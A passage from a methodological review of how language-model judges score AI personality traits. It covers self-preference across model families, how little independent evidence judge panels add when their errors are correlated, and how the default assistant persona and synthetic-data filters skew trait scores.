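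*Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring the personality of AI models, provides some direct evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared ten models' replies with GPT-4o's on 40 traits, such as politeness. The researchers used GPT models, which are related to neither judge, as a baseline to remove general differences between the judges. Replacing the Gemini judge with the Claude judge lowered the Gemini models' trait strength by 0.025 on average and raised the Claude models' by 0.016, relative to this baseline.

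Those average shifts are small, but the shifts differ between traits. The contrast was statistically significant for 17 of 40 traits in the Gemini models and 13 of 40 in the Claude models, far more than chance would usually produce. Many of these traits are features of a single reply, and the models were not playing personas, so the result may not apply to Big Five scores.

Two other results suggest that model family matters little for some purposes. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) used GPT-4o to rate the style of advice, then repeated the ratings with Claude Sonnet 5. On text written by GPT-4o, the two judges agreed on the direction of 12 of 13 effects, all except directness. In the round-trip study of life stories, recovery was similar whether or not the writer and scorer came from the same company. But a constant bonus for text from the judge's own model family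 could have gone unnoticed in both studies.

### A crossed test for traits

A direct test would adapt the design by Awuni and colleagues. Each of several families would supply one model to write replies with high, low and no persona for each trait, and a different model to judge. Every judge would score the same replies on a scale of 1 to 5.

Comparing judges on the same text is no longer enough, because nothing stops a judge from giving everyone high scores. Suppose two judges give these average extraversion scores to replies by extraverted personas:

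| Invented scores | Text by a GPT model | Text by a Claude model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT judge | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Claude judge | 4.1 | 3.9 |

The GPT judge scores the GPT text 0.5 points higher than the Claude judge does. It also scores the Claude text 0.3 points higher, so 0.3 points of that gap come from the GPT judge scoring higher in general. The remaining 0.2 is the family effect. With only two judges, we can't tell whether the GPT judge favours GPT text or the Claude judge favours Claude text, which is a reason to include more families.

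The other personas would help identify the cause. If related judges simply add a bonus, they should give higher extraversion scores to both extraverted and introverted personas. If they share conventions with the target, they should score the extraverted personas higher and the introverted ones lower. Neuroticism offers another test. A judge that favors familiar text should score a related model's anxious persona as less neurotic, while a judge that shares its conventions should score it as more neurotic. To see how much familiarity contributes, researchers could record the likelihood each judge assigns to the text, and repeat the test after an unrelated model has rewritten every reply in one style.

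This test would still miss a stereotype that every family shares, because all the judges would favor it equally and γ would be zero. Chen and colleagues found that training Llama and Qwen models on the same conversations reduced their self-preference. In a personality study, such training could give two judges the same stereotype and so make them look fairer.

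## Judges from other model families and panels of judges

Researchers who worry about favouritism usually choose a judge from another company or average the scores of several judges. Either step helps only to the extent that different models make different mistakes.

### A judge from another company

In *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness*, Jayakumar, Dash and Mukherjee (2025) built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, one introverted and one extraverted, to answer questions about Matthew Arnold's poem "Dover Beach". They chose Google's Gemini as the judge because a model that grades its own text may agree with itself too readily, which is the usual reason for using a judge from another model family. They gave Gemini a definition of extraversion that included "sociable" and "talkative", and it labelled each reply introvert or extrovert.

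Gemini labelled most replies from both chatbots "introvert". It used "extrovert" only slightly more often for the extraverted chatbot, even though that chatbot wrote longer replies and used emojis throughout. Many of the reasons it gave, such as "detailed explanation" and "analytical", would fit any expert. A personality program trained on Reddit comments also rated both chatbots as introverted, perhaps because its training data covered 7,134 introverts and only 1,920 extraverts. In a preliminary assessment, human linguistic experts found the intended personality in most conversations.

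Using Gemini as the judge ruled out self-agreement, but Gemini still treated expert explanation as a sign of introversion. The prompts may be partly responsible, because they added only a few words about tone to the role of poetry expert. Jayakumar and colleagues also warn that judge and target may have been trained on overlapping text, a problem that choosing a judge from another company doesn't solve.

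Nagao and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to score GPT-5.2 for the same reason, then had OpenAI's o3-mini score the English conversations again. Correlations between the two judges' scores ranged from 0.50 for agreeableness to 0.90 for neuroticism. Since o3-mini comes from the same company as GPT-5.2, the high correlations suggest that family preference did little to change which conversations scored higher, but they don't rule out a constant bonus added to every score. The judges' average scores for the same kind of conversation typically differed by 0.3 to 0.6 points on the five-point scale, depending on the trait.

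When a study compares targets from many companies, a single judge may be related to some of them. Contreras used judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and no judge rated its own provider's models. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But different pairs of judges then score GPT and Claude targets, so a difference in the judges' strictness can look like a difference between the targets.

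### Fifteen observers, one model

Psychologists often ask several people who know a person to rate that person's personality. In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) adapted this method to language models. They had GPT-4o play 100 characters with assigned Big Five levels and gave each character 15 observers: five relatives, five friends and five coworkers. Each observer held five conversations with the character and then filled in a 50-item questionnaire about it. The researchers averaged the 15 sets of ratings.

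The prompts gave the observers different names, ages, genders and relationships to the character, but GPT-4o did all the rating and also played the character. An appendix repeats the experiment with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 and reports each model's results separately, but no panel mixes models.

Adding observers brought the average rating closer to the assigned trait level, and the gains mostly levelled off after five to seven observers. But every observer had its own conversations, so larger panels also had more of the character's behaviour to rate. A single judge that read all the conversations might have done as well, but the study didn't test this.

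Averaging ratings can't remove systematic errors, as Huang and Hadfi acknowledge. Observers rated the characters 0.91 points more agreeable, on average, than the characters rated themselves, and the gap was similar for the other two models. The observers may have been more accurate, since their agreeableness ratings differed from human ratings by an average of 0.47 points, compared with 1.19 for the self-reports, although only 16 people took part. One character, Ethan, was prompted to have the lowest possible level of agreeableness and rated his own at 1.7. In conversation he was unadventurous but apologised for not being more help, and the observers rated his agreeableness at 3.0.

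### How many independent judges a panel is worth

The value of a panel depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of k judges makes errors with variance σ², and that any two judges' errors correlate at ρ. The variance of their average error is then:

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

For n fully independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the effective panel size:

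n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A panel of nine judges is equivalent to nine independent judges if their errors are uncorrelated, but to only one if their errors are identical. If the correlation between errors, ρ, is above zero, the panel cannot be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent judges, however many the researcher adds.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whichever one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The judges' errors correlated at 0.391 on average, so:

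n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

The nine judges therefore provided about as much information as two independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

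On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Researchers need an answer key to find out which judge is best, though, so these results don't show that they should always use one judge. Human annotators share errors too, but less so, with corresponding effective sizes of 4.0 to 5.8 across the three sets.

### Errors shared across companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that models from different companies make similar mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models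 also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

A panel of the best available models may provide little more independent evidence than a single judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) tested ten judges that chose the better of two replies. The judges were five small open models, each used with two prompts. Their errors correlated at 0.21, which made the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. For three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5), the correlation was 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

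| Number of judges | Effective size at ρ = 0.21 | At ρ = 0.39 | At ρ = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 4.9 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The table applies the formula to the correlations from the two studies, before rounding.

Hossain and colleagues warn that a panel's effective size doesn't predict the accuracy of its majority vote. The three leading models were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, so the 0.56 describes how they shared a small number of mistakes. A mixed panel of 11 leading and small models had an effective size of 3.8. Its majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better (71.3 against 68.0 percent).

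How votes are counted affects how confident a researcher can be. Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference in 79 percent of repeated samples of 100 reply pairs when they treated every vote as a separate observation, but in 52 percent when they counted each pair once. A personality researcher who has ten judges score 100 replies likewise has 100 observations, not 1,000.

Scoring a personality trait is more like rating a text on a scale than choosing between two replies. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The judges rated essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. On all seven sets of texts with rating scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. For essays by language learners,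 average agreement was 0.38 among judges and 0.18 between judges and people, where 1 is perfect agreement.

When Jev was confidently wrong on a rating scale, the other judges repeated its answer 96 percent of the time, when 50 percent would be expected if errors were independent. Pooling the judges' verdicts never significantly improved on the best single judge. Noise in the human ratings could explain part of the low agreement with people. But Perplexity's Decider, another model that returns only probabilities, matched the human rating on 51 percent of essay scores, about as often as one person matched the others. The three language model judges matched it on 14 to 30 percent. Rao and Callison-Burch can't explain the Decider's success, but it shows that a judge can avoid an error that many others share.

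### Trait ratings have no answer key

All of these studies compare judges with an answer key or with human labels, but nobody has the correct extraversion score for a chatbot. Human ratings can be used instead, but they can be wrong too. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and a human one. Their analysis implies a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies. But if the human rating of a résumé was too harsh, every model's error on that résumé shifts in the same direction, which can raise the correlation even if the models have nothing in common. Mistakes in human ratings of personality traits would have the same effect.

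The choice of standard also changes how much a panel is worth. Take the starting example from the path model, in which the label and display correlate at 0.9, the display and each judge's score at 0.9, and the display and behaviour at 0.3. Suppose that nine judges read the same texts and that each adds only its own random noise. A judge's error is the part of its score that the chosen standard doesn't predict. The errors of any two judges then correlate as follows:

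| What the score is supposed to measure | Correlation between two judges' errors | Nine judges are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the display in the text | 0 | 9 |
| The assigned label | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| Behaviour in other tasks | 0.80 | 1.2 |

This panel is as good as it could be at measuring how extraverted the text sounds, but it is little better than one judge at measuring behaviour, because every judge relies on the same display, which is only loosely related to behaviour. Real judges probably also share errors in reading the display, so the 9 in the first row is a best case.

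### Scoring text without a language model judge

If all language model judges share errors, a researcher could try a different kind of scorer. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (February 2026) tested one based on embeddings. The method has four steps:

- The researcher writes an anchor statement for each point on the scale. For satisfaction, the anchor for 1 begins "Terrible" and the anchor for 5 begins "Excellent".
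- An embedding model converts the answer and the five anchors into lists of numbers, and the program calculates how similar the answer is to each anchor.
- Because the similarities are usually close together, the program stretches them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1.
- It turns the stretched similarities into weights that strongly favour the closest anchors. The score is the weighted average of the scale points, rounded to a whole number.

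In one example, a person says they may buy again, depending on what the shop has. The five similarities run only from 0.812 to 0.895. After stretching, the anchor for 3 has a value of 1 and the next closest has 0.31. The weight is proportional to exp(value / 0.15), so the anchor for 3 gets about 100 times the weight of the next closest, and the answer gets a 3.

For the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 345 survey answers, each intended to express a particular rating. Three scorers then tried to recover the intended rating:

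| Scorer | Exactly right | Average error | Variance of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| Embeddings | 50% | +0.08 | 0.87 |

Switching from Claude to GPT-4o made almost no difference. The two models gave the same rating to 86 percent of the answers, and the variance of their errors was nearly identical. The study concludes that ratings by language models look artificially precise, regardless of who wrote the text. However, the low variance is weak evidence of bias, because a better scorer's errors also vary less, and the embedding method was wrong half the time. The close match between Claude and GPT-4o is more informative, because it shows that a researcher may gain little by switching to another company's model.

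Claude's accuracy was 14 points lower on generated answers than on human-written ones. The embedding method's accuracy fell by 15 points, and GPT-4o's fell by only 5 to 8, depending on the wording of its prompt. If Claude had an advantage on its own text, its accuracy should have fallen less than that of the other two, so these results give no sign that self-rating inflates accuracy.

The experiment used consumer surveys, and a single researcher assigned the correct ratings for the 69 human-written answers. For Claude's answers, the correct rating was the one in its instructions, so the experiment measured how well that rating could be recovered from the answers. Claude and GPT-4o could both have done well because they associate similar wording with a mildly dissatisfied customer. Embedding models also learn from much of the same web text as chat models, a limitation noted in the study.

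Embeddings would be a poor remedy for stereotypes in trait scoring. Text scores higher the closer its meaning is to the anchor, so a reply about loving parties would score highly for extraversion if the anchor mentioned parties. In a pilot with 17 answers, vivid anchors improved accuracy by 29 percentage points over formal ones, but a vivid anchor for extreme extraversion would probably resemble the caricatured party reply.

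### What a judge from another family removes

An unrelated judge removes the advantage a target gets from a writing style shared with a judge from its own model family. It also removes the effect of any conventions that only one family uses to show a trait. Both benefits require the judge to be unrelated, which is hard to confirm when developers train models on other companies' outputs. Averaging scores from several unrelated judges reduces random error and the effect of individual models' quirks.

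Using judges from other model families, or a panel of judges, does not remove a conception of the trait that all the judges share. Contreras found a possible sign of such a conception on the responsiveness scale, where the models' self-descriptions matched the judges' ratings better than they matched human ratings. A shared preference for long, neatly formatted or enthusiastic replies does not seem to explain this, because the correlation between self-descriptions and judges' ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.67 after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks. Both may instead reflect something less superficial, such as a common idea of a good assistant.

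Checking whether judges agree can't reveal a bias they all share. Disagreement is often more useful, because it points to ambiguous replies or to a rubric that leaves a trait undefined. Even when there is a correct answer, unanimity doesn't guarantee that the judges have found it. In Kohli's test, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and they were wrong on 9 percent of those.

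## Traits the judge was trained toward and the default assistant as zero point

Developers at different companies have trained nearly all judges to be helpful, warm and careful assistants. This training could distort trait scores in two ways. A judge may treat warmth or care as signs of a good answer, and so score quality when the researcher asked about agreeableness or conscientiousness. A judge may also treat the default assistant as having no personality, so that its scores measure how far a text departs from the assistant's usual character.

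### How post-training moves trait scores

Researchers study the effects of post-training by comparing base models, which have only learned to continue text, with the assistants that developers make from them. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that post-trained models had higher self-reported openness, agreeableness and self-regulation and lower neuroticism, and that their answers varied less. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) also found that post-training moved Big Five scores toward socially desirable traits.

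Zierahn and colleagues gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models. Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in scores, and four of the five traits were almost impossible to tell apart (correlations of at least 0.92). An assistant's high score for agreeableness may therefore reflect a general tendency to give desirable answers.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found a similar tendency in 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires. A single dimension accounted for 47 percent of the differences between models. This figure is compatible with the 3 percent because it is a share of those differences, however small they are. Models at one end were more likely to claim inner experiences such as bodily sensations, and those at the other end gave more socially desirable answers. Plisiecki and colleagues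 suggest that developers may have trained models to be agreeable but not to present themselves as human. They didn't test this, and they note that models from one company can differ widely. For example, GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score of all 50 models, at −10.3, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.4.

These results come from questionnaires, and post-training may change a model's self-description more than its behaviour. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions on questionnaires about prosocial traits and on a second measure of values. Scores on the second measure didn't consistently follow the questionnaire scores. They rose in seven cases and fell in five, with an average change of zero. *MTI* (2026), which measures behaviour, found that post-training shifted a Llama 3.1 model's reactivity, compliance and resilience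 by 0.40 to 0.50 but its sociality by only 0.02. This result comes from a single pair of models, so it is only a hypothesis that post-training changes some traits more than others.

### The default assistant's scores

*Stories of Your Life as Others*, the round-trip study, also tested three models without giving them anyone's personality profile. The models filled in the 60-item HEXACO questionnaire about themselves. Separately, each told a life story with no personality specified, and Sonnet scored the stories on the same 60 items. The scores run from 1 to 5:

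| Trait | Models' own questionnaire answers | Sonnet's scores for their stories | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 5.0 | 4.4 to 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Emotionality | 1.0 to 1.3 | 2.2 and 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Extraversion | 3.4 to 4.8 | 4.0 to 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Agreeableness | 4.4 to 4.8 | 3.6 and 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.9 to 5.0 | 4.1 and 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Openness | 4.6 to 4.7 | 4.3 to 4.7 | 3.7 |

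Where the table gives two story scores, they are for Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash. The other story scores include GPT-4.1.

The most extreme figures, near 5 for honesty-humility and conscientiousness and near 1 for emotionality, come from the questionnaires, although the paper's main text reports them as the models' "resting personality" in a discussion of stories written without a profile. The story scores are milder, with emotionality 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than in the questionnaires, possibly because the interview includes questions about challenges in the narrator's life, which invite some fear and sadness.

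The default character is also stable. When the researchers repeated the tests, a model's scores typically varied by 0.1 to 0.2 points, compared with 0.55 to 0.75 points among the stories based on 290 people.

These results count against the idea that judges treat the default assistant as neutral. Sonnet described the narrators as unusually honest, open and outgoing, when a judge that saw the assistant as neutral should have scored the stories near the middle of the scale or near the human average. But we can't tell whether the stories displayed those traits or whether Sonnet assumed them when the text gave little evidence. Having Sonnet score neutral text written by people would help to separate these explanations. Sonnet also answered 60 specific questions, and a judge with a one-line rubric may be more likely to treat an assistant's manner as ordinary.

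Switching to another judge would probably not have changed the zero point much, because the two scorers mentioned earlier made nearly identical errors (a correlation of 0.994). For honesty-humility, the study estimates that the default character raised scores by 1.78 points and the participants' profiles lowered them by 1.41, leaving an error of 0.37. The 1.78 is hard to reconcile with the table, where GPT-4.1's honesty-humility is 1.6 points above the human average in the questionnaire and 1.0 above it in the story. The mismatch may arise because the participants scored below that average, but the estimate is best treated as approximate.

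Removing safety training doesn't necessarily make a model less likely to fall back on its default character. The researchers had Gemma 3 27B write personality prompts for the 15 people who least resembled a typical assistant, then repeated the test with a version without safety training. The match with the people's real profiles fell from 0.71 to 0.65 overall, and from 0.41 to 0.12 for honesty-humility. The study concludes that portraying unpleasant people depends on a model's ability and not only its willingness, though it tested only 15 profiles.

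### Finding the default persona inside a model

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default assistant in models' internal activity. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. A model judge removed replies that didn't show the role. For each role, the researchers averaged each model's activations over the remaining replies to get a list of numbers, then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

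In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. On a scale where the most extreme roles are 0 and 1, the default assistant was 0.03 from the consultant end. It was fairly ordinary on the next nine directions, where it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end.

When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, the main direction ran from "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" to "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm". So inside these models, being conscientious and calm is closely tied to being the assistant. A prompt for a flippant character may move a model away from its default in several ways, and a judge could mistake some of the other changes for flippancy.

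The main direction depends partly on the list of roles, which the researchers drew up with Claude Sonnet 4. A list without ghosts and bards might have produced a different direction. The study also examined models as writers, so it doesn't show that a judge scores other texts relative to its own default.

A judge with less post-training might not be neutral either. When Lu and colleagues pushed two base models, Gemma and Llama, toward the assistant end, both described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma mentioned outgoing and anxious traits less often, and Llama mentioned creativity and curiosity less often. The assistant therefore seems to build on helpful human characters that the models had already learned from text.

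The default also shifts with the topic of conversation. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's awareness. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position. A baseline from coding questions could therefore be a poor zero point for a study of emotional conversations.

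The default assistant also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the direction from role play to the default assistant in 31 languages, using Qwen3-32B. Similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, where 1 means the same direction. Two separate extractions in the same language had a similarity of 0.97 for English and 0.89 for Swahili, so noise is unlikely to explain Swahili's low similarity to English.

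In languages with less text on the web, the default state was generally further from the assistant end of the English direction (rank correlation 0.83). GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts, and nobody checked the translations, which may have been worse for those languages. Still, if a study finds less conscientious replies in Swahili than in English, the cause may be a difference in the default assistant rather than in how well the model follows a persona prompt.

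### How the zero point changes a reported shift

Suppose a researcher tells a target to be careful and organised, and a judge gives its replies an average of 4.7 for conscientiousness. With a careless persona, the average is 3.0. In this invented example, the default assistant scores 4.5 and the average person would score 3.7. The size of each shift depends on the comparison:

| Zero point | Careful persona (4.7) | Careless persona (3.0) |
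|---|---|---|
| Default assistant (4.5) | +0.2 | −1.5 |
| Average person (3.7) | +1.0 | −0.7 |
| Middle of the scale (3.0) | +1.7 | 0 |

The same replies and judge's scores give different results depending on the zero point. If the zero point is the default assistant, the target seems much better at being careless than at being careful. If it is the average person, the careful persona is the more distinctive one. If it is the middle of the scale, the careless persona has no effect.

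The difference between the two personas is 1.7 points whichever zero point the researcher chooses, so comparing high and low personas avoids part of the problem. But the scale's ceiling still limits the scores. If the default already scores 4.5, a target can score only half a point higher, however conscientious it becomes.

A ceiling effect may explain some of the results that Nagao and colleagues obtained with GPT-5.2, because they prompted only for high levels of each trait. When they varied only the trait prompt and the role, the prompt accounted for about 93 percent of the variation in neuroticism scores but only 5 percent in agreeableness scores. An already calm and agreeable assistant can become much more neurotic but only slightly more agreeable. A ceiling effect could also explain why the study's two judges agreed least about agreeableness, since most conversations would have scored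 about the same.

In the same study, the "no personality" baseline varied with the role the model played. Without any trait prompt, GPT-5.2 came across as more conscientious when it played a salesperson or a customer than when it chatted, and as more open when it chatted. For openness, the role accounted for 42 percent of the variation in scores and the trait prompt for 25 percent.

Even the wording of a neutral instruction can change a model's scores. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gave models questions about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy with no instruction, with "You are an AI assistant", and with an instruction that called the assistant helpful, honest and harmless. The last instruction lowered the scores for all three traits. A researcher who uses such an instruction as the baseline will report a larger shift for a manipulative persona than one who leaves it out.

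### Which qualities judges reward

A judge trained to value certain qualities might credit a reply with more of them because it prefers that reply. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to examine this. In the study, 21 models, none from OpenAI or Anthropic, compared 50,013 pairs of replies. Each judge chose the better reply overall and, in separate questions, the reply with more of each of 87 attributes, such as warmth or detail. The study then estimated how strongly each attribute predicted a judge's overall choices.

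Correct answers and a good strategy for the task were among the qualities that counted most in a reply's favour, and harmfulness counted most against it. Some social qualities also mattered. In an analysis of 19 judges, five gave empathy one of their three largest positive weights, and Gemma 3 27B gave it more weight than correctness.

The table shows how strongly some attributes predicted overall choices, where 1 is the average attribute. It also shows how often two judges agreed about which reply had more of the attribute:

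| Attribute | Influence on overall choice | Agreement when judges preferred the same reply | Agreement when they preferred different replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 3.9 | 92% | 66% |
| Well-calibrated confidence | 1.9 | 88% | 62% |
| Following instructions | 2.3 | 91% | 75% |
| Empathy | 1.6 | 93% | 88% |
| Warmth | 1.4 | 91% | 86% |
| Verbosity | 0.8 | 94% | 93% |
| Friendliness | 0.6 | 87% | 84% |
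| Enthusiasm | 0.4 | 91% | 90% |

Judges that preferred different replies agreed about which reply was warmer almost as often as judges that preferred the same one. Agreement about correctness, calibration and following instructions dropped much more when their preferences differed. A judge's preference for a reply may therefore distort scores for conscientiousness, which resembles doing a task well, more than scores for warmth or enthusiasm.

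These figures include only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer after the replies swapped places. For warmth, about 14 percent of the cases where the judges preferred different replies met this condition. When Cao and colleagues used a single reading of each pair instead, judges agreed no more often about attributes than about which reply was better (both about 77 percent). Like any check of agreement between judges, the method also can't detect a bias that they all share.

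### When self-reports match judges better than people

Researchers need human ratings of the same replies to find out whether judges share a bias. Contreras collected such ratings for the 25 models in the June 2026 questionnaire study described earlier. The study's five scales are responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Responsiveness, which Contreras calls a broad "good assistant" factor, covers adapting to users, structuring answers and engaging with requests.

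After the questionnaire, the models answered 20 everyday prompts five times each, for a total of 2,500 replies. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated all the replies except those by their own provider's models, and 151 people rated 300 of them. Contreras averaged the ratings for each model and compared them with its self-description:

| Scale | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
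|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The gap between 0.53 and 0.18 on responsiveness could arise if models use a similar idea of a good assistant when they describe themselves and when they judge others. However, developers also train models to be cautious, and the guardedness scale shows no such gap. Training toward a quality is evidently not enough to make self-reports match judges' ratings of it.

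Contreras also asked whether the three correlations for responsiveness could arise if self-reports, judges and people all measured the same thing. Let I be a model's self-report score, J the judges' score, H the human score and F the model's true responsiveness. With every score standardised, the simplest account is:

- I = aF + noise
- J = bF + noise
- H = cF + noise

The loadings a, b and c lie between 0 and 1 and show how closely each score follows F. If the three noise terms are unrelated, two scores can correlate only through F, so:

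- r_IJ = ab
- r_HJ = bc
- r_IH = ac

Multiplying the correlations that involve the judges gives r_IJ × r_HJ = ab × bc = b² × ac = b² × r_IH. Since b² cannot be greater than 1:

r_IH ≥ r_IJ × r_HJ

For responsiveness, the right-hand side is 0.53 × 0.59 = 0.31, or 0.32 using unrounded figures. The observed correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.18, which is 0.14 too low. These figures would require b² to be about 1.7, but it cannot exceed 1, the value for judges who track responsiveness perfectly. Taken at face value, the result rules out a single common factor.

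Random noise in the human ratings (H) doesn't explain the shortfall, because it lowers r_IH and r_HJ, and so both sides of the inequality, by the same factor. Noise does affect the simpler comparison of 0.53 with 0.18, because the human ratings had a reliability of only 0.47. Correcting for this raises the 0.18 to 0.26.

The bound doesn't settle the matter, mainly because 25 models are too few to estimate the correlations precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between r_IH and the bound runs from −0.36 to +0.07, so the true correlation could satisfy the inequality. Several of the models also come from the same developers, which makes the effective sample smaller. The direct comparison of 0.53 with 0.18 was significant (p = 0.042), but this is the uncorrected test mentioned earlier.

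Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks also shrinks the shortfall. With these controls, self-reports correlate with judges at 0.67 and people correlate with judges at 0.58, which puts the bound at 0.39. The correlation between self-reports and people rises to 0.30, which is 0.09 below the bound.

Even a clear violation in a larger study would not prove that judges and self-reports reflect the same idea of a good assistant. People and judges read some of the same replies, so if a model did unusually well in those replies, both would rate it highly and their noise terms would be correlated. This would raise r_HJ, and therefore the bound, even if self-reports and judges had nothing in common beyond F. A follow-up could avoid this by having people and judges rate different replies from each model.

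### Length and verbosity

The verbosity scale measures unrequested material such as disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help, so a long reply to a difficult question need not be verbose. Yet the judges' ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in a model's replies, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Contreras treats this as an example of judges' known bias toward length.

The real difference may be smaller. The human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of only 0.31, which limits how strongly they can correlate with anything. Dividing the correlation of 0.44 by the square root of 0.31 corrects for this and gives about 0.79. With more ratings per model, people might turn out to rely on length nearly as much as the judges did, but a correction based on such low reliability is very uncertain.

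Length is a particular problem for extraversion, because rubrics often define an extravert as "talkative". A persona that writes more could get a higher score without sounding more sociable. Researchers could compare replies of equal length, but people who talk more tend to be more extraverted, so this could remove part of the trait along with the bias.

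## Personality datasets written and checked by language models

Researchers who want to train a model to display or recognise a trait need thousands of labelled examples. Collecting these from people is slow, so many researchers have language models write them. The usual procedure is a loop:

- A researcher gives a model a trait label, such as high extraversion, and the model writes a dialogue to match.
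- A second model, or the same one again, reads the dialogue and reports which trait it shows.
- The researcher discards dialogues that fail this check, or has the model write them again.
- The remaining dialogues train or test the next system.

The check catches mistakes, such as a supposed introvert who spends the whole conversation planning a party. But it can also reject a dialogue that shows the trait subtly.

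### How a filter concentrates stereotypes

Suppose a model writes 1,000 dialogues for extraverted characters. All of them express extraversion, 700 in a stereotyped way and 300 subtly. The checker passes 95 percent of the stereotyped dialogues and 20 percent of the subtle ones:

| Invented example | Written | Passed | Share of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 700 | 665 | 92% |
| Subtle | 300 | 60 | 8% |
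| Total | 1,000 | 725 | 100% |

The checker was right about 72.5 percent of the original 1,000 dialogues. If the researcher tests it again on the 725 that remain and it gives the same answers as before, it will score 100 percent, because the filter has removed every dialogue it got wrong.

Replacing the rejected dialogues doesn't help. If the replacements have the same mix as the original dialogues and go through the same checker, a full set of 1,000 will contain about 917 stereotyped dialogues and 83 subtle ones. Each pass through the checker multiplies the ratio of stereotyped to subtle dialogues by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. If a new model trained on the filtered set reproduces its mix, and the same checker filters the new model's output, the stereotyped share rises from 92 to 98 percent.

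A filtered test set can also overstate the accuracy of other systems. Suppose a classifier recognises extraversion in 98 percent of stereotyped dialogues and 60 percent of subtle ones. It will correctly classify about 95 percent of the filtered set, which is mostly stereotyped. If only one in five of extraverts' everyday conversations is stereotyped, it will recognise extraversion in about 68 percent of their everyday conversations.

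The effect depends on the gap between the pass rates for stereotyped and subtle dialogues, which researchers rarely measure. If the checker passed 80 percent of the subtle dialogues, the stereotyped share would rise only from 70 to 73 percent.

### Two pipelines from 2024

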